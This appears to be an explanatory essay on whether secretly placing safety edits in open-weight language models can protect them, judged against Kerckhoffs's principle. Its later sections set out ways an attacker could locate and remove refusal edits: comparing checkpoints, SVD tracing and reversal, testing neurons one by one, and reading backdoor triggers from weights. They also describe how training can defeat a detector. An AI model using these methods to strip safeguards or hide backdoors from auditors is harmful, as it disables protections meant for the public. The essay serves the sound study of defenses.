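# Can Hiding the Location of Safety Edits Be a Sound Defense for Open-Weight Models?

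## What a safety edit is and what hiding its location means

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. Before publishing one, developers often make safety edits, which are changes to the parameters meant to make the model refuse harmful requests or to remove dangerous knowledge from it. Anyone who downloads the model can try to undo these edits. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports thousands of text models that people have retrained specifically to disable the safeguards.

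A developer might respond by keeping secret where in the model the edit is. An attacker who doesn't know which of several billion numbers implement the safeguard may have to search for them, or may wreck the model by changing too many. How much this hinders the attacker depends on what "where" means.

### Weights, activations and a rank-one change

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers (32 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B). *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes a model's weights as the numerical parameters that define its behavior. The weights are stored in the downloaded file and stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular input.

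Most weights belong to matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. A matrix W takes in a list x and outputs a new list, y = Wx. Each layer has an attention part, which combines information from different positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes the MLP as two matrices. The first produces one intermediate activation per neuron, and the second holds one row per neuron, called a "value vector". The MLP's output is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. Each neuron therefore adds a fixed pattern to the output, with a strength that depends on the text.

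Suppose W has rows (3, 1) and (0, 2), and a developer edits it by adding a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (−1, −2). The edited matrix W′ has rows (4, 3) and (−1, 0). Two short lists describe the added matrix completely. The first, (1, 2), is the input pattern it responds to, and the second, (1, −1), is the direction in which it changes the output. Mathematicians call such a change rank-one.

| Input x | Output before the edit, Wx | Output after the edit, W′x |
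|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (5, 4) | (10, −1) |
| (2, −1) | (5, −2) | (5, −2) |

The input (1, 2) matches the pattern, so its output moves by five times (1, −1), while the output for (2, −1), which is perpendicular to the pattern, doesn't move. The edit is therefore very selective, even though it altered every weight in the matrix. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-one change can alter all 16.8 million entries, yet 8,192 numbers are enough to specify it. The edit's location could mean either the entries that changed or the direction the change responds to, and hiding one is quite different from hiding the other.

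### How much of the model an edit touches

Fine-tuning is the usual way to make a safety edit. The developer continues training the model on chosen examples, without picking which weights to change. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples contain the desired answers, such as refusals. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after each kind of training. Supervised fine-tuning changed 85–94% of the weights. Reinforcement learning changed between 4% and about 32%, scattered over nearly every matrix, and the change within each matrix had almost the highest possible rank. Much of this training was for mathematics or general helpfulness, so the figures describe the methods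 more than they describe safety edits.

Even when a change is that widespread, the part of it that produces refusals can be compact, so there may still be a location to hide. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) took two safety-trained models and copied selected weights from each into a matching model that lacked the training. On 30 harmful prompts from one benchmark, copying only the MLP weights produced a hybrid that refused 27, while copying only the attention weights produced one that refused 10. They then added MLP weights four layers at a time, always choosing the block that raised refusals most, and layers 8–11 came first in all six searches. The prompt sample is small and the searches cover only two model families, but an attacker who had read the paper would have a decent first guess about where to look.

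In a targeted weight edit, the developer selects weights by a formula and changes only those, without further training. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, ran models on paired prompts, one asking for a bad behavior and one for a good alternative. They scored each weight by its size and by how much more active its input was under the bad request, then rescaled the top 4% in every attention and MLP matrix. Averaged over five models, the share of sexist answers to prompts that demanded them fell from 57.9% to 24.3%. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, had a narrower target: "safety neurons" in the MLP layers that react differently to harmful and harmless requests. They computed a low-rank change to those neurons alone, to extend a model's English safety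 behavior to languages with less training data. The earlier studies they build on attribute safety behavior to under 1% of a model's parameters, but disagree about whether those parameters are mostly in the MLPs or in attention.

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model rather than train the model to refuse requests for it. In one common family of methods, the developer trains the model until hazardous text produces scrambled activations at a chosen layer, while harmless text produces nearly the same activations as before. In a typical set-up from *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), the chosen layer is layer 7, and training updates one MLP matrix in each of layers 5, 6 and 7. Updating only these three matrices saves memory and follows earlier work. This is about as concentrated as a trained edit gets, and anyone familiar with the convention would know where to look for it.

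### Four things a developer can hide

The developer can hide that an edit exists at all. Li and Kim (2026), in *Position*, discuss a related practice they call "Secret Alignment," in which protective behaviors stay inactive until a particular trigger appears in the input. They argue that everyone should presume it insecure until rigorous, standardized evaluation supports the claim of protection. Hiding the existence of an edit conceals little when the edit produces ordinary refusals, since a user who sees the model refuse knows that something makes it refuse.

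A developer who discloses the edit can still hide the method. The attacker then doesn't know whether to look for a few rescaled weights, a low-rank change or a change spread across many weights. The attacker has to use some trial and error, but the list of known methods is short and mostly public.

The method can also be public while the developer keeps the edit's location secret. The location is the set of layers, matrices, neurons or directions that the developer edited. How much this hides from an attacker depends on how the developer chose the location. If the developer chose layers 8–11 because edits work best there, the attacker can repeat the reasoning. The attacker can also search by block, since a 32-layer model divided into blocks of four layers has only eight blocks to try.

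Finally, the developer can choose the location at random and keep it secret. The secret is then a key, a small random value that determined the location. Everything else about the scheme can be public, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires of a secure system. Guessing the location quickly becomes hopeless as the number of weights grows. There are about 75 million ways to pick 5 weights out of 100, and a real matrix has millions of weights.

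In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built something close to this to test unlearning methods. They trained the personal details of invented people into language models, and each group's details could update only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. A classifier that looked for statistical traces of this restriction scored 0.485, compared with 0.438 for random guessing, and they concluded that there is "no naive way to reverse the mask design". This was one simple check, so it is weak evidence about what a determined attacker with other tools could do. In *Secret Coordinates*, Choi instead uses the key to select the coordinate system in which the developer writes out the weights. The published model behaves exactly as before, but an edit that was simple in the developer's coordinates looks dense in the published ones.

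### Where the edit is written and where the refusal happens

A huge number of possible locations protects a safeguard only if the attacker has to find the right one, which may not be necessary. A change to a matrix in layer 8 alters the activations that leave that layer, and every later layer works on the altered activations. The resulting behavior can therefore form in layers far from the weights the developer changed.

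A model can recognize a harmful request at one layer and refuse it at another. *SafeDepth* (2026) studies models that run or skip individual layers to save computation. In that study, a simple classifier using the activations at layer 16 separated harmful from harmless prompts with a score of 0.946, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Yet on prompts the classifier strongly marked as harmful, a change at a single later layer could switch the outcome from safe to unsafe or the reverse.

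For hidden edits the more worrying evidence is in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026). It concerns the refusal direction, a direction in a model's activations that separates requests it refuses from requests it answers. The researchers estimated this direction in models that had been through supervised fine-tuning, and then tested it on versions that had gone through various further kinds of safety training. Across four model families, the old direction kept its function under every training method but one. The methods changed the weights in different ways and mostly left refusal running through the same internal channel. An attacker who can observe that channel by running the model has no need of a list of edited weights. (None of these training methods was an attempt to hide the channel, so the result doesn't show that hiding it is impossible.)

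Experiments on factual knowledge also suggest that where a model stores a fact matters less than one would expect for removing or rewriting it. Lee and colleagues trained facts into a random 10% of a model's value vectors, then tried to make the model forget them by changing either those same vectors or a different random 10%. Across four unlearning methods and two models, changing the different vectors worked about as well as changing the original ones, and none of the differences was statistically significant. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reached a similar result for rewriting facts. After accounting for which layer was edited, where the model seemed to store the fact explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation in success.

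By contrast, Boglioni and colleagues found that knowing the true location can help. When they gave it to a simple unlearning method, fewer of the erased email addresses resurfaced after further training than with leading methods that lacked this information. For numerical details such as phone numbers, the best of the methods without the location held up equally well. More durable erasure helps someone who wants to remove knowledge permanently, but it is probably less useful to an attacker removing a refusal, because nobody will train the refusal back into the attacker's own copy. All of these experiments tested facts, though, and refusals may behave differently.

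### What changes when the weights are public

With a closed model, the developer can monitor use, block accounts and put filters around the model. Casper and colleagues explain that releasing the weights removes these options. Users can easily switch off any filter shipped with the weights, and no one can monitor the copies centrally. An attacker has the whole model and can run it on any input, read every activation and try any number of modifications on a private machine. If a modification ruins the model, the attacker can reload the original file and start again.

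Release is also irrevocable. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to an earlier version after outside evaluation found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than three million downloads a month, which the company cannot roll back in this way.

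A defense that relies on a secret is hard to repair after a model's weights are released. Unlike a leaked password, a leaked key can't be replaced in copies people have already downloaded, so the developer can only use a new key in the next release. A better hiding place or a fix for a flaw in the scheme would also reach only new releases. An attacker who removes the safety edit can publish the resulting model, and others can then use it without having to find the edit themselves.

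Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and fine-tuning doesn't require the attacker to know where the edit is. Hiding the edit therefore can't provide complete protection, and a developer can only hope to make the safeguard harder to remove. The defense should be judged by which attackers it hinders and for how long.

Choi proposes measuring how much protection the secret gives as a ratio. It is the least effort needed to make a given change to the model without the key, divided by the least effort needed with the key. A ratio of 1 means the secret gives no protection. The ratio for a given model varies with the attacker and their resources. It may be large for someone who runs standard editing tools without suspecting a secret, much smaller for someone who knows the scheme and can make broader changes, and close to 1 for someone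 who recovers the key or bypasses it. A ratio of 50 is a lasting obstacle if every attacker has to do the extra work on every copy, but only a delay if one attacker can do it once and upload the result.

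## Secret designs and secret keys

Most security engineers hold that a system's design should be public and only a small key should be secret. People who propose hiding a safety edit soon hear this view, usually as the slogan "no security through obscurity". The slogan simplifies the arguments behind it, which count against some hidden edits much more than others.

### The enemy knows the system

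The principle goes back to the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs. His 1883 *La cryptographie militaire* set six requirements for a cipher that an army could use over the telegraph. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The system here means the codebooks, tables and machines, not the key. Kerckhoffs reasoned that if every officer who sends messages carries the codebook, the enemy can capture it in any skirmish, even if nobody on the staff is corrupt. He urged the war ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and neighboring countries could copy.

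Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries thought he was asking too much. They argued that wartime orders matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough. Kerckhoffs answered that some messages matter for much longer, such as those from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it, and that once the enemy has broken one message, they can instantly read every other message in the same key. Open-weight models raise similar problems, because people go on using them long after release and whatever one attacker learns about a model's weights holds for every copy.

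The American mathematician Claude Shannon made the principle a formal assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He defined a secrecy system as a set of transformations, one for each possible key. He assumed that the enemy knows the whole set and how likely the sender is to pick each key, but not which key the sender picked. All the secrecy comes from the other keys the sender might have used. A system with only one possible transformation has no secrecy, because the enemy can reverse it.

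Shannon expected the objection that real codebreakers often don't know which system they face. He answered that one can treat this ignorance as part of the key. If the enemy can't tell which of three ciphers the sender used, the choice of cipher is the first part of the key, and it multiplies the possibilities by three at most. He also thought that anyone who relies on a system for long has to expect the enemy to discover it. AI researchers use the term "adaptive" for an attacker who knows which defense the developer used and adjusts to it.

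Shannon's theory of secrecy leaves out invisible ink and other ways of hiding that a message exists, which he called "primarily a psychological problem". A developer who hides the existence of a safety edit relies on this kind of concealment, so Shannon's theory can't measure how much protection it provides.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) applied the same idea to computers, listing "open design" among eight principles for protecting them. Under this principle, a mechanism should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard than a design, and not on attackers' ignorance. Reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and skeptical users can check that it is adequate. Saltzer and Schroeder added that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret. This last point may not fully apply to open-weight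 models, because the developer distributes the weights but not the record of how they changed. How well the secret survives depends on how much of that record an attacker can reconstruct from the weights.

### Secrecy as the main defense or as an extra layer

Defenders can still keep a design secret. Saltzer and Schroeder report in a footnote that people used to military security generally accept that a mechanism shouldn't depend on attackers' ignorance, but that some would keep the design secret anyway. A secret design may make breaking in more work and, especially, raise the attacker's risk of getting caught. With an open-weight model, the extra work is the main benefit left, because failed attempts don't alert anyone.

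*The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) considers what AI developers can learn from this history. It concedes that the intuition behind hiding is "in a technical sense correct". If developers build in the best protections they have and don't disclose how these work, attackers first have to figure that out. But it objects to using obscurity as the main protection, which it calls risky at best and a source of false security at worst.

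Kerckhoffs tells of a coded dispatch that reached the French war ministry during the Russo-Turkish war, when the head of the cipher office was away. The minister didn't know the key, so he asked a staff officer to try without it, and the officer deciphered it in a few hours. Until then, the ministry had no reason to doubt its cipher. The developer of a hidden edit is in a similar position. If nobody has published a way to find the edit, it may be well hidden, or nobody may have looked, or someone may have found it and kept quiet.

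Secrecy is more defensible when it adds to protections that work without it. In *Principles of Computer System Design*, Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009) recommend redundant defenses, so that an attacker has to find a flaw in each and be lucky enough that the first flaw gives access to the second. They say this offers no guarantees but seems to work in practice.

Whether a safety edit depends on secrecy becomes clear if we consider what would happen if its location were published. If the developer measured how hard the safeguard was to remove for attackers who knew the location, the published figure would still hold, and secrecy was only an added protection. If attackers could then remove the safeguard in minutes, secrecy was the whole defense. A downloaded model has no monitoring or enforceable filters around it, so anything that backs up the hidden edit must also be in the weights or come from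 what the developer left out of the training data.

### What outsiders lose

Hall and colleagues also complain that secrecy keeps out people who would have found the flaws. Security researchers call this the "many eyes" argument. Saltzer and Kaashoek give the example of Wired Equivalent Privacy, an early Wi-Fi security standard. The committee that wrote it charged a substantial fee to join, which apparently put security researchers off. When researchers examined the finished standard, they immediately found several problems.

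But openness doesn't guarantee useful scrutiny. The longer version of *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* cites the security writer Bruce Schneier's caution that open source improves security only if people actually study the code and developers fix bugs promptly. Released models don't get prompt fixes. In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) argue that the comparison between language models and open-source software fails for this and other reasons. Programmers write code for people to read, but a model's weights show no clear link to the behavior they produce. When someone does find a weakness, the easy repairs aren't robust, and a robust one would probably require retraining the model.

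This weakens the argument that outsiders will improve a model by inspecting its weights. It does much less to weaken the argument for publishing the hiding method, which is a short algorithm. Other researchers can read it, apply it to their own models with their own keys, and try to find the edits. Cryptographers test ciphers in the same way, and a developer can invite such tests without revealing where any edit is in a released model.

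Hiding safety edits also makes the released model harder for honest auditors to check. Among other things, auditors look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Zingg and colleagues list the available checks, which include statistics on the weights and probes of the activations. An auditor works from the same file as an attacker, so an edit that is well hidden from one is probably well hidden from the other. If a check does find the edit, the auditor sees an unexplained, deliberately disguised change that may look just like a backdoor. This problem is worst for protective behaviors that stay dormant until triggered, because they have the same structure as a backdoor and differ only in purpose. A developer who had planted a real backdoor could also pass it off as a hidden safety edit.

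The developer could give the key to a few trusted auditors, but that raises Kerckhoffs's worry about how many people hold the secret, and Saltzer and Kaashoek warn that restricted reviews may not include the right people. Still, hiding the edit takes away less assurance than it first appears to, because auditors can't rule out backdoors even in models whose weights, data and training code are all public. According to Zingg and colleagues, a few poisoned documents are often enough to plant a backdoor, and training a frontier model again on the same data doesn't reproduce the same weights. Users of even a fully public model therefore have to trust its developer a good deal already. If the edit is hidden, they have to trust the developer slightly more, with slightly less evidence.

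### Can an edit location be a key?

Saltzer and Kaashoek describe a key as a secret that designers have concentrated in one corner of a system, where they can remove it and easily change it. An edit location has to meet four requirements to do this job:

1. It has many equally likely values.
2. The released weights don't give it away.
3. An attacker can't confirm a guess piece by piece.
4. The developer can replace it after exposure.

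A secret of n bits has 2ⁿ equally likely values, so each extra bit doubles the search. Llama 3.1 8B has 224 large matrices, seven in each of its 32 layers (four for attention and three in the MLP). If a developer edits one of them at random and keeps the choice secret, that secret has less than 8 bits, and an attacker needs at most 224 guesses to find it.

Choosing neurons gives far more possibilities. The model has 14,336 neurons in each layer, or 458,752 in total, so there are about 10⁵⁰ ways to choose ten. That is about 166 bits, within the range of 128 to 256 bits that Saltzer and Kaashoek give for the keys of many ciphers.

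The count holds only if the developer chose at random from all of them. If the attacker expects the edit to be in layers 8–11, as Zong and colleagues' results would suggest, the number of possibilities falls by a factor of about a billion, but 136 bits remain. If the developer picks ten neurons at random from the hundred that score highest on a published measure, only 44 bits remain. If the developer takes the top ten, no bits remain, because the attacker can compute the same list. Developers use such scores to find the weights where an edit works best and does the least harm to the rest of the model, so choosing at random makes the location harder to guess but probably makes the edit worse.

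A developer can also lose the randomness by accident. Kerberos, a widely used system for proving identity over a network, gave out temporary 56-bit keys. In 1986 its designers put in a stopgap that generated these keys from the time of day. Saltzer and Kaashoek recount that in 1996 two graduate students discovered the stopgap was still there and that a computer could search all its possible keys in seconds. Until then, the system had appeared to work properly. Machine-learning code usually makes its random choices from a starting number called a seed. A 32-bit seed gives the ten neurons at most 32 bits of secrecy, and practically none if the seed is 42, as researchers' seeds often are.

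**No leakage.** Shannon's definition of leakage suits this problem well. Before an interception, the enemy assigns a probability to each possible message. Under perfect secrecy, the interception leaves those probabilities unchanged. For a hidden edit, the test is whether examining the weights changes how likely the attacker thinks each location is. Odd statistics in the changed weights might reveal the location, or, if the unedited checkpoint is also public, comparing the two might reveal it all at once.

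A large number of keys does not protect against leakage. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! keys, or about 88 bits. Yet Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of encrypted English are enough to identify a single solution, given unlimited time, because ordinary language is so repetitive.

**No piecewise confirmation.** Such ciphers can also be broken quickly in practice, because the codebreaker can guess the key piece by piece. Kerckhoffs solved a short French example by assuming the most common symbol stood for E. That led him to one short word, whose letters filled in parts of others. Each word that made sense confirmed his earlier guesses.

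Saltzer and Kaashoek describe the same weakness in Tenex, an early time-sharing system. Tenex compared a password with the stored one character by character and stopped at the first mismatch. A user could tell from a side effect in the computer's memory whether the comparison had got past a given character. There are about 209 billion possible passwords of eight lowercase letters, but someone who can check one letter at a time needs at most 208 tries, 26 for each letter.

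An attacker can find ten hidden neurons one at a time if each has an effect that can be tested alone. This takes at most 458,752 tests, one for each neuron, because the attacker never has to consider combinations. At one test per second, that is about five days on one machine.

| Secret | Bits if the attacker must guess it whole | Most tests needed if each part can be checked alone |
|---|---|---|
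| One matrix of 224 | 7.8 | 224 |
| Eight lowercase letters | 37.6 | 208 |
| Ten neurons from a public shortlist of 100 | 44 | 100 |
| Ten neurons from four known layers | 136 | 57,344 |
| Ten neurons from the whole model | 166 | 458,752 |

Redundancy among the neurons can defeat this shortcut. If any nine of the ten are enough to keep the safeguard fully working, disabling one neuron changes nothing, and the attacker has to test pairs. There are about 105 billion pairs, and only 45 consist of two edited neurons. Finding one of these by testing in random order takes about 2.3 billion tests on average, or 73 years at one per second. A thousand machines would cut this to about a month. The other eight neurons are then easy to find, because with one of the pair disabled, disabling any of them has a visible effect. If the safeguard keeps working until all ten neurons are disabled, testing smaller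 groups reveals nothing, and the attacker faces the full 166 bits.

Redundancy hides a safety edit only if removing one of the edit's neurons, or even a few, causes no measurable change. An attacker with the weights can measure the probability of a refusal and the activations that lead up to it, as well as whether the model refuses. If removing one neuron lowers that probability from 99.9% to 99.7% and the attacker can measure the difference reliably, the attacker can identify the neuron even though the model still refuses. Preventing any measurable change is difficult in a network where every neuron adds its own contribution to the output. Spreading the safeguard over more neurons makes each contribution smaller, but it may also let the attacker weaken the safeguard without identifying any of them.

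**Replacement after exposure.** Part of Kerckhoffs's third requirement is that the correspondents can change the key whenever they like. Gantmann and Akhawe remark in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people often forget this clause when they cite the more famous one before it. An edit location fails this requirement because a model's release cannot be undone. Kerckhoffs thought the ability to change keys was essential, but also a deceptive advantage that no one should count on in a long campaign.

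This failure also occurs in cryptography. Changing a cipher's key protects future messages but not one the enemy has already intercepted. A released model is like the intercepted message, so its key has to stay secret for as long as the model is worth attacking. The developer can at least use an independent random key for each release, so that exposing one location doesn't reveal the others. If several releases share a secret method, exposing it compromises them all.

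### Every key is hidden information

A defender of hidden edits can reply that a key is hidden information too. If hiding information were unsound in itself, encryption would be unsound, so the objection has to concern the quality of the secret. The reply is right, and Shannon in effect accepted it when he counted ignorance of the system as part of the key. On this view, an obscure design is a bad key because it has few plausible values, employees and published papers reveal it, and replacing it means inventing a new design. This fits the general rule that Petitcolas (2023) draws from Kerckhoffs in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, that any secret is a potential source of breakage, so designers should have few secrets and be able to replace them easily.

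The reply also requires the developer to say how strong the secret is. For example, the developer could claim to have chosen ten neurons at random from 458,752 and give evidence that no test reveals them individually. Other people could then try to disprove that claim. Saying only that the edit's location is undisclosed doesn't show how strong the secret is.

Even a perfect key protects only what an attacker can't reach without it. Saltzer and Kaashoek point out that an open design with few secrets provides no security by itself, and that the foundation of security is checking every request. A good cipher comes close to this because there is no practical way to read the message without the key. But an attacker who has downloaded a model doesn't need to know the edit location, because fine-tuning bypasses it. Even with a 166-bit secret, breaking the defense therefore takes no more effort than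 the easiest attack that ignores the secret.

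## What released weights reveal about an edit

An attacker who also has an earlier version of the model can locate an edit by comparing the two versions, which reveals every changed weight. Without an earlier version, the attacker has to examine the published weights alone. This works well on some kinds of edit and badly on others, and researchers have rarely tried it on safety edits.

### Comparing with the unedited checkpoint

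If the unedited checkpoint (the model before the safety edit) is public, an attacker can subtract its weights from the released ones, and the difference will be nonzero for every weight the developer changed. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this takes an ordinary computer minutes. Hiding an edit in ten randomly chosen neurons gives about 166 bits of secrecy, and the subtraction removes all of it.

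The difference between the original and edited weights can also reveal which subjects were edited. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, studied methods that use a formula to rewrite what a model says about chosen subjects. Each rewritten fact normally adds one to the rank of the difference, so the rank gives the number of facts. They assumed an attacker who has both versions of the model, knows the editing method and has a list of candidate subjects that includes the true ones. Across three models, this attacker identified between 93% and 100% of the edited subjects on average. Researchers have proposed such edits as a way to erase private data, but this attack can reveal whose data was erased.

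Developers don't always control whether the unedited checkpoint is public. A company that adds a safety edit to somebody else's open-weight model can't withdraw the original. A developer who trained the model from scratch can keep the checkpoint private, as some hidden-edit defenses assume, but others may be able to reconstruct it from released models that were fine-tuned from it. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) reconstructs original weights from a few low-rank fine-tuned versions.

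An attacker who has the unedited checkpoint often has no reason to find the edit, since that checkpoint has no safeguard to remove. Comparing the two checkpoints matters mainly when the release includes other training that the attacker wants to keep. For example, many companies publish a raw base model next to a version trained both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. Subtracting the base model's weights from the trained version's gives the combined changes from both kinds of training. Since supervised fine-tuning changes most of a model's weights, a list of the changed ones does little to locate the safety edit. To narrow the search, the attacker has to find some structure in the difference.

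### How an edit can show without a comparison

Singular value decomposition (SVD) is a standard way to find structure in a matrix. It can be applied to the difference between two versions, or to an edited matrix with nothing to compare it with. It splits any matrix M into a sum of rank-one matrices, called components:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component responds to one input direction, v, and writes to one output direction, u. Its strength is the number σ, called a singular value. The input directions are all perpendicular to each other, and so are the output directions. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has up to 4,096 components, listed by convention from strongest to weakest.

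Suppose a matrix has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Its two components are the input directions (1, 1), which it multiplies by 1, and (1, −1), which it multiplies by 3. A developer then makes a rank-one edit along (1, 1), either a strong one that adds 4 to every entry or a weak one that adds 0.5.

| Matrix | Rows | Strength along (1, 1) | Strength along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | (2, −1), (−1, 2) | 1 | 3 |
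| Strongly edited | (6, 3), (3, 6) | 9 | 3 |
| Weakly edited | (2.5, −0.5), (−0.5, 2.5) | 2 | 3 |

After the strong edit, the leading component lies along (1, 1), so an attacker can find the edit's direction without ever seeing the original matrix. After the weak edit, the leading component still comes from the original model. Deleting the leading component of the strongly edited matrix removes the edit, but it also removes the original matrix's strength of 1 along (1, 1). The attacker therefore doesn't recover the original matrix exactly, though the loss may be small in a matrix with thousands of components.

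Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, tested this idea on four language models. They wanted to help defenders undo malicious edits, but the technique doesn't depend on whether the edit was malicious. Most of their edits used ROME, which replaces one fact by making a rank-one change to one MLP matrix in a middle layer. In GPT2-XL, the leading component of the edited matrix pointed in almost the same direction as the edit (a similarity of 0.98 out of 1). In GPT-J the similarity was 0.77. In Llama 3 the edit was spread over the first several components, and the best match averaged only 0.37.

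They then ran two tests. In the tracing test, they tried to name the new answer an edit had inserted, without knowing the question. They trained part of the model on 600 edited matrices whose inserted answers they knew, then gave it matrices it hadn't seen. In the reversal test, they deleted up to 15 leading components and checked whether the model's next token (a word or piece of a word) matched the unedited model's.

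| Model | Inserted answer named correctly | Original answer restored by deleting one component | Best restoration rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99% | 87% | 94% (11 components) |
| GPT-J | 98% | 32% | 80% (14 components) |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 5% | 80% (15 components) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 32% | 63% (10 components) |

Tracing worked nearly as well on kinds of fact absent from the training examples. Reversal removed the inserted answer more often than it restored the original, although about a quarter of the inserted answers remained on Qwen2.5. It didn't noticeably harm Llama 3, which scored about the same on six language tests before and after.

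Both tests started from the edited matrix, so they show what an attacker can do once they know the location. An appendix covers finding the edited layer, with mixed results. In the two GPT models, more than 80% of the rows in the added matrix pointed the same way. This made the rows of the edited matrix unusually similar to each other, so the matrix stood out clearly from those in other layers. In Llama 3, the edit pushed about half the rows one way and half the other, and the edited matrix did not stand out in this way.

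Youssef and colleagues did find another sign of editing that worked on Llama 3. Deleting a matrix's leading components changed the model's output on unrelated text more if the matrix had been edited. As they deleted more components, Llama 3 gave an average of 1.84 different outputs per prompt with edited weights and 1.36 with unedited ones. That gap may be too small to identify one edited layer among 32. But an attacker who knows that the edit is in one MLP matrix of this kind has only 32 candidates and can try them all.

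The signs were much weaker with AlphaEdit, an editing method that confines each change to input directions the model's other knowledge doesn't use. Tracing identified the inserted answer less than 3% of the time. Reversal still restored 81% of answers in GPT2-XL and 64% in Llama 3, but this required deleting 475 and 2,162 components, respectively. AlphaEdit is designed to avoid damaging the rest of the model, so a developer trying to hide an edit could probably do better. But AlphaEdit gave no protection against comparison with the unedited checkpoint, which let Sun and colleagues identify the subjects of its edits as reliably as those of an older method. Hiding edits like these therefore requires keeping the unedited checkpoint private.

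### Removing one edit and keeping the rest

Deleting whole components also removes other edits in the same matrix that the attacker may want to keep. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a method meant to be more precise. It learns which entries within the leading components to shrink and leaves the other entries mostly unchanged. The researchers made 100 factual edits to a model, then tried to reverse 50 of them without using the original model.

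For ROME edits to Llama 3 on a standard set of facts, the share of targeted answers that matched the original model's rose from 28% to 76%. The model kept 84% of its answers on the other 50 edited facts, compared with 31% when the researchers deleted the components outright. Results were worse for MEMIT, which spreads each edit over several layers. The share of targeted answers matching the original model's rose from 21% to 59%, and the model kept only 55% of its other answers.

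The method requires the edited matrices and a list of the edited facts. Factual edits are hard to list because a false answer looks the same as a true one. Refusals are much easier to list because the attacker can see which requests the model refuses. Nobody knows whether a refusal edit can be separated from the rest of a matrix as cleanly as a single fact can. The MEMIT results suggest that a developer can make an edit harder to remove by spreading it over several layers, even if the attacker knows which ones.

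### Reading a trigger from fine-tuned weights

ROME and related methods use a formula to make a compact change to the weights. Fine-tuning spreads its changes much more widely, but *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) shows that it can still leave a readable trace. Khilar trained backdoors into small language models, the largest with about half a billion parameters. The phrase "Quartz ledger:" made one model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested.

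Khilar's detector examines a suspect model's weights without running the model. It subtracts the base model's weights and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. These scores are nearly useless on their own, because unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of the same base model produce similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. The detector therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a few harmless fine-tunes. In all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase. For example, when the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens.

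This is a problem for protective behaviors that stay inactive until a trigger appears, at least when the base model is public. An attacker with this detector could start from one of the trigger's words, so the trigger may be easier to guess than the developer hoped.

However, Khilar also found that whoever trains the model can defeat the detector by adding the detector's own score to the training objective as a penalty. In all eight models trained this way, the detector no longer ranked a trigger token first, while the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy didn't change. A developer could presumably hide a safety edit the same way. But in each of the eight models, the trigger still ranked first in some individual part of the network, and it lost that rank only when the detector combined the parts. A somewhat different detector might therefore find it, and after release the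 developer can't change how the edit is hidden.

Reading a trigger also doesn't tell the attacker which weights to change. When Khilar restored every weight the detector had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. Detection may also be harder in larger models. Khilar cites a study in which another weights-only detector scored 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters but only 0.65 on models with 7 billion, on a scale where 1.00 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

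Language models have recently started to do this inspection. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports a test in which they tried to find a poisoned model by reading its weights as plain text, without running any code. OpenAI's Astra flagged a small model poisoned during its original training in all 10 runs, and one poisoned by later fine-tuning in 7. The fine-tuned model differed from its clean version by small changes across all the weights, and many fine-tuned safety edits change a model in the same way. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes a script that condenses a weight change into one page for a language model to review, using the leading components and a set of harmless fine-tunes for comparison. With tools like these available, a developer can't assume that attackers will find inspection too tedious.

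### How much of this applies to safety edits

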